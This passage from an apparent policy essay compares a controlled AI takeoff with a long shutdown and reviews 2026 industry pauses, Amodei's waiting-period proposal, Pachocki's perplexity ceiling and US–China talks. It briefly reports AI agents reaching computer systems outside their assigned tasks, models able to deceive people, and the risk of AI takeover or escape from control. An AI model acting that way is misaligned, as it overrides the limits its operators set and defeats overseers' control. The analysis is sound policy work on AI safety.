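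The two positions differ mainly over what a safety case has to show. A defender of controlled takeoff would let development continue if developers could show that people could stop a system from doing serious harm even if it were misaligned. Scher and colleagues want experts to agree first that alignment itself works. The defender's standard would let AI advance while alignment was still unsolved, so a controlled takeoff could use stronger systems for research.

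The two sides were surprisingly close on the politics. The post's author described a shutdown as Plan A plus two or three more steps, and saw no reason why those extra steps would be impossible if the rest were achievable. The defender guessed that a shutdown would be somewhat harder to achieve politically, but wasn't sure. Plan A automates much of the economy before the handoff, so people who dislike new technology might well prefer a shutdown.

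Both expected things to go very badly by default, but they differed in how much hope they placed in current alignment methods. The defender thought years or decades of extra time would substantially improve the odds, and that only someone who considered current approaches almost hopeless should give up Plan A. The post's author thought people kept overlooking the hardest parts of the problem. If those parts defeat every current approach, a slow takeoff gives researchers more time to make the same mistakes with stronger AI.

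Neither side wanted to ban superintelligence forever. The post agreed that, after a long halt, a slow takeoff would be better than a fast one, and pointed out that governments could make the takeoff slow when the time came. They could do this only if the agreement were still in force.

The AI Futures Project calls a shutdown "Plan S". *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* advises choosing Plan S if the deal looks stable and stronger AI would either help little with safety or add more danger than it removed. The summary says a well-run Plan A would probably work, but even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse into another race within about a decade. One author ranks Plan S well above a race that relies on a government's or company's lead.

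### What people would do with decades

Supporters of a very long shutdown often want to use it to make people more intelligent. In a discussion that the AI Futures Project started, one supporter compared building superintelligence now to making an irreversible decision while drunk or tired. The same person imagined average IQ rising by three standard deviations, or 45 points, to a level that about one person in 740 reaches today.

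A smarter population might solve alignment, or find ways to postpone superintelligence for longer. The supporter argued that if everyone's IQ were instead 45 points lower, people would probably never have noticed the danger, even if they somehow built superintelligence.

The most promising method is to select or edit embryos. Another participant thought a gain of at least two standard deviations was very likely, and three to six fairly likely, even in the first generation. These are an enthusiast's guesses, and the participant acknowledged that the effects of many genes might not simply add up. Improving adults looks much harder. A researcher who had proposed editing genes in adult brains said the proposal had been far too optimistic, because it would need major breakthroughs in gene editing and in delivering the edits to the brain. The same researcher thought embryo methods were quite likely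 to work within a couple of decades.

Even then, the children would have to grow up. If the method took 20 years to develop and the first children started doing research at 25, they could begin work on alignment about 45 years from now.

A member of the scenario's team thought it would take at least 40 years to raise the whole population's intelligence by that much, and doubted it would happen even in 60. Many people find the idea abhorrent, and attitudes might change only after the first enhanced children were adults. A small group of brilliant researchers could appear sooner, but many people at Anthropic and OpenAI are already highly intelligent, and smarter people might build superintelligence faster. The supporter replied that most enhanced people would want to stop anyone who tried to build it.

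The team member would also use a long delay for other things. Developers might have to prove that a system was safe before building it, instead of critics having to prove that it was dangerous. Public debate could improve, and inspectors could get reliable lie detectors and monitoring equipment that protected privacy. Most of these changes would also help a controlled takeoff, and some might arrive sooner with better AI. Human enhancement is the main reason to want several decades, and the defender of Plan A said they would like to wait for it too if the world could.

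### How long an agreement might last

A controlled takeoff needs much less time. Thomas Larsen spoke in Axios' *First look* (2026) of spreading development over "maybe a decade or so". The illustrative table below shows how much the shorter duration matters if an agreement has the same chance of collapsing every year.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 30 years | Lasts 45 years |
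|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 55% | 40% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 10% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% | 1% |

An agreement with a 5% yearly risk of failing has a 60% chance of lasting ten years. A shutdown would need a yearly risk of only 1.7% to have the same chance of lasting 30.

One *AI 2040* author estimated a 35–40% chance that an international deal would dissolve or become badly impaired within five years, or about 8–10% a year. At that rate, a deal would have only a 5–8% chance of lasting 30 years in good condition. The author attributed roughly half of this risk to impairment, so the chance of a deal lasting 30 years without dissolving would be higher, at about 26–32%. The author gave wide error margins, and nobody has run such an agreement before.

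The yearly risk may differ between the two plans. A simple ban makes violations more obvious and leaves less to argue about. Companies wouldn't ask regulators to raise the capability ceiling every few months, and governments wouldn't see their rivals collecting huge numbers of chips. One supporter cited the world's restraint on human cloning and, to some extent, nuclear power as signs that a long halt is possible. But a government could expect a far greater advantage from superintelligence than from either of those technologies.

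A controlled takeoff might last longer than a shutdown because countries would have less reason to leave when their citizens were already getting much of the benefit of better AI. Better AI could also make cheating harder. In *Plan A by AI 2040*, the deal becomes more stable once lie detection works well on humans, because anyone who refuses a test needs an excuse. *AI 2040* guesses, for this kind of reason, that a shutdown would be more likely to collapse, but isn't confident, since progress in AI could also destabilise the deal.

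Which plan is safer also depends on how well each would work if it lasted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of an AI takeover is 5% after a 30-year shutdown, 20% after a ten-year controlled takeoff, and 50% if either collapses early.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Total risk with a shutdown | Total risk with a controlled takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 23% |
| 2% | 25% | 25% |
| 5% | 40% | 32% |
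| 10% | 48% | 40% |

With these numbers, the shutdown is better only if the yearly chance of collapse is below about 2%. But a collapse could be more dangerous during a controlled takeoff, because AI would be stronger and there would be many more chips. At a 5% yearly chance of collapse, the controlled takeoff would lose its advantage if a collapse raised the risk of takeover to about 71% instead of 50%. Davidson's doubts, published by Forethought, about the threat to destroy compute are a reason to take this possibility seriously.

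Governments could make the collapse of a shutdown less dangerous by dismantling the chip industry. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant proposed destroying many existing AI chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories depend on. If the agreement then failed, the participant expected countries to need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading models again, which would leave time to negotiate a new agreement. This estimate gets some support from China, which has spent years trying to build the most advanced kind of chipmaking machine. Another participant cited a Reuters report that China had a prototype in 2025 but hadn't yet made a working chip with it.

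A member of the scenario's team thought this plan might be as good as Plan A or better. But it would be extremely expensive, and a country that had secretly kept some chips would gain a larger advantage. It would also be hard to reverse if governments later decided they needed more compute for safety research.

A halt of a few years is a less drastic option. The version of Plan S that *AI 2040* favors would stop progress for at least three to five years, then resume it at a slower pace than Plan A. If an agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 77% chance of lasting five years. Governments could use the halt to find out whether their inspections work before they have to judge any safety cases.

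## The pauses and pacing proposals of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026, and by the end of November the heads of both companies wanted the whole industry to accept limits. How close these measures come to a controlled takeoff depends on whether they slow more than one stage of development, whether they bind rivals, whether outsiders can check them, and whether the time gained goes to alignment research.

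### OpenAI's two pauses

The pauses between August and October followed incidents in which AI agents reached computer systems outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts tasks and its developer rewards good results. The two-week pause covered training meant to prepare the latest models for release. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources to safety. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

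A second pause, in September, was shorter but broader. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and halted much of their internal use. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days later.

OpenAI spent the pause testing and repairing its security. METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

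A controlled takeoff needs strong models to be safer to run and harder to steal. Better security achieves both, but it doesn't show anyone how to align the next model.

OpenAI says the September pause had a "real competitive cost", and that the company makes such decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards (quoted in NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). This is the difficulty with Greenblatt's Plan C, in which a company can slow down only as much as its lead over rivals allows.

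### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but its February 2026 policy dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic has since paused some work. On 31 August, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped the higher-risk part of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. Other training continued.

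In the autumn Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. The company said the delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if safety and security weren't good enough by January. No incident had prompted the delay. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also paused the general release of new frontier models. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Anthropic as giving two main reasons for the delay: the security of the model's weights and "the quality of its alignment".

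That makes it closer to a controlled takeoff than OpenAI's pauses are, because some of the time is meant for alignment. It is unclear how much, since the only result Anthropic has quantified concerns security.

The delay may also set progress back by less than six weeks. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. If researchers kept looking for better methods at that pace during the delay, they would make almost as much progress in six weeks as in twelve without AI, and the January model would start from the methods they found. Moving staff to security presumably reduced this effect, though nobody has published figures showing by how much.

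*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the pause had happened, since nobody else saw the original start date and Anthropic decides when the work is good enough. The post also notes that Anthropic had already told investors, in the October prospectus for its stock market listing, that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement there could have legal consequences. It concludes that Anthropic probably did move something, but a prospectus can't show what the staff did with the extra weeks. METR has had evaluators working with Anthropic since October, so the company could let them confirm publicly when the training run begins and what changed beforehand.

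### A waiting period for every new model

The January delay applies to one model, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants restraint that continues as models improve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that AI companies should slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He linked this goal to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July.

Amodei thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of that time. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believes even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. He adds that pacing doesn't mean halting training.

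His plan has three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government help because some forms of coordination raise legal problems. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he also wants to keep advanced chips from China so that China doesn't overtake the United States during a slowdown.

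*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which Amodei published on 30 November, outlines a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also pace frontier development generally and set a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Under the speed limit, which is the most specific part, a company that had trained a new frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. During those two weeks, it can use its newest model for alignment, security and other safety work, but not for capabilities research.

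The wait costs less time than its length suggests, because the company can keep using its previous model. If the new model would make capabilities research *s* times as fast as the old one does, the wait delays progress by

length of wait × (1 − 1 ÷ *s*)

Suppose the new model would double the speed of research. During a 14-day wait, the old model does work that the new one would have finished in seven days, so the wait delays research by seven days.

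| Speed-up from the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

The rule has the most effect when each model is a large improvement on the last, which is also when people most need time to study the new one.

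But the delays are small next to the year or two that Amodei hopes for. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) assumes that a takeoff would pass through six more generations of Claude, which Häggström considers optimistic. If each generation doubled the speed of research, six 14-day waits would delay the takeoff by 42 days. Six 90-day waits would delay it by about nine months, and gaining a full year would take waits of about four months each. Häggström, who wants development to stop, compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85.

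Fourteen days is very short, but the principle is right for a controlled takeoff because the wait applies to every new model, and each model is used for safety research first. A legislature could also lengthen an existing wait more easily than it could create one in an emergency.

The exemption for safety work will be hard to police. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful, and for now Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work. Embedded evaluators could check these decisions if they had enough access. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the access companies have given so far falls short of what they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. He also doubts that audits will have much effect unless there are legal consequences for failing them.

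### A ceiling based on predicting text

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed something closer to a capability ceiling. He had already co-written a September paper on the speed of AI progress with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others. According to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026), some tentative extrapolations in the paper suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects lasting months.

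In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which OpenAI published on 22 November, Pachocki asked developers to agree on common limits and not to cross them until people could better understand and monitor AI. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

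PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that the logarithm of OpenAI's score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8. If those are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to about 2.2. Models gained new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity as the score fell.

A major advantage of basing a ceiling on perplexity is that a developer can measure perplexity during pretraining, before anyone knows what the finished model can do. The measurement also doesn't depend on whether humans or AI systems did the research.

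Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists several weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledged. Developers train and test their models on different text, so their scores are hard to compare, an objection Microsoft's AI chief also made. Perplexity also has an unknown minimum, because nobody can predict text perfectly. As models approach it, smaller improvements in the score will mean larger gains in ability, so regulators who relaxed the limit by equal amounts would allow bigger and bigger jumps in ability.

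The most serious gap is that perplexity doesn't measure gains made after pretraining. Reasoning step by step makes a model far more capable without improving its perplexity. A company could therefore stay within the limit and keep improving its models through reinforcement learning, much as companies could keep improving their algorithms under a freeze on chips. Pachocki also wants to use other measurements, and the ceiling would depend heavily on them.

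He didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should start. Sam Altman nevertheless called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and proposed limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, because even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control. The limits could rise as safety measures improved and people became more capable. They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has also rejected any "handover" of society to AI. These statements conflict with the ending of *AI 2040*, in which people slow down for a decade so that they can safely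 hand society over to AI. If the companies mean what they say, their limits would have to continue after alignment was solved, and they would need a way to stop less cautious developers indefinitely.

### Whether the companies would keep to a joint limit

Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Altman had talked to his staff in September about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. The Information reported in *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* that he has also taken staff through three proposals the industry has discussed, and it expects the companies to struggle to agree.

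After Amodei's September essay, Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, and that companies could choose not to release what they developed. Holding back releases reduces misuse by the public but does little to slow a takeoff if companies keep using the models internally.

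Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article hostile to Amodei's plan. Releases are weak evidence of how fast Google's research is moving, and Google may have slowed work that outsiders can't see. But they show why Anthropic might hesitate to extend its own delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

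### Arguments against slowing

President Donald Trump's main objection is that the United States would lose a race. He rejected Amodei's September proposal and said in November that "whoever wins SI wins". SI, short for superintelligence, is his administration's term for AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he opposes any regulation that would "control or stifle" the technology or destroy its potential, though he says it has some bad elements that need watching.

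This is a good objection to a long pause by American companies alone. It is much weaker against a slowdown that China joins, and it fails if the winner can't control what it has built. Amodei accepts part of it. He calls stopping "infeasible and undesirable", partly because of the danger that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to slow China down.

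America's lead limits what a purely American law could achieve. Amodei estimates that the lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. In the example of six generations, 90-day waits would delay American companies by nine months, which could use up all of a six-month lead and most of a 12-month one. Export controls could lengthen the lead, which is partly why Amodei wants them.

But those controls make China less willing to cooperate. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve American dominance. *AI 2040* offers China near parity in exchange for inspections. China's leaders would have less to gain by agreeing to Amodei's plan, under which they would coordinate on safety while the United States kept China behind.

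Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects to giving regulators so much power. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also expects rules for frontier companies to favour incumbents, which can afford large legal teams and would help write the rules. A smaller rival might never catch up if the rules became stricter just as it reached the frontier. A uniform waiting period is harder to manipulate than a safety case that officials judge at their discretion, so this objection applies less to the speed limit than to Amodei's other principles.

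Other critics suspect a commercial motive, because Anthropic published the November essay 11 days after its shares began trading. Investors may like a company that looks responsible. This possible motive is a reason to want independent checks on what Anthropic does, but it doesn't affect whether a 90-day wait would make AI safer.

### What governments have agreed

On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It might help outsiders see what the companies are doing, but it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

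Congress may want more after the Democrats' sweeping victories in November's midterm elections. One Democratic congresswoman, Yassamin Ansari, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA. A bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the dialogue in September, in remarks quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He said the two governments would set up a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents, and that he expected them to share good practice in testing models before release. Mint's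 *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that the two governments would take the dialogue forward in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi Jinping were about to meet.

The leaders met there for an hour on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks includes this. According to the Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. News reports don't describe a separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place outside the leaders' meeting.

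Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* says the leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

A warning channel could help a later agreement, since governments that exchange incident reports have some basis for judging each other's honesty. But nothing either government has announced would slow AI development or let one country inspect the other's data centres.

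### The measures compared

| Measure | Slows more than one stage? | Binds rivals? | Can outsiders verify it? | Does the time go to alignment research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | No | No | No public check | Partly, as resources moved to safety |
| OpenAI's September pause | No | No | Partly, but evaluators had not verified the fixes | Mostly to security |
| Anthropic's August pause | No | No | No public check | Unclear |
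| Anthropic's delay until January | No | No | Possibly, through METR | Partly, alongside security |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Yes, very slightly | No | Possibly, through METR | Safety work gets the new model first |
| Amodei's proposed law | Yes | American companies only | Yes, if evaluators get full access | Safety work gets the new model first |
| Pachocki's common limits | Yes, if companies raise them in steps | Only companies that agree | Partly, because scores are hard to compare | Partly, as limits rise only after progress in monitoring |
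| White House accord | No | Signatories, without enforcement | Partly, through auditors | No such requirement |
| US–China dialogue | No | No | No inspections | No, though the countries may share testing methods |

None of the measures already in force requires a rival to slow down. The two that would slow the industry at several stages, Amodei's law and Pachocki's limits, are still proposals, and each could make up for a weakness in the other. Amodei's waiting period needs no agreed measure of ability, so it could start before companies had found a way to compare their perplexity scores. But unless the agency extended it, it would end after a fixed time whether or not safety research had succeeded. Pachocki's ceiling would stay in place until researchers reached the agreed milestone. However, his proposed milestone concerns monitoring, so a company could meet it by getting better at catching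 misbehaviour without making its models better aligned.
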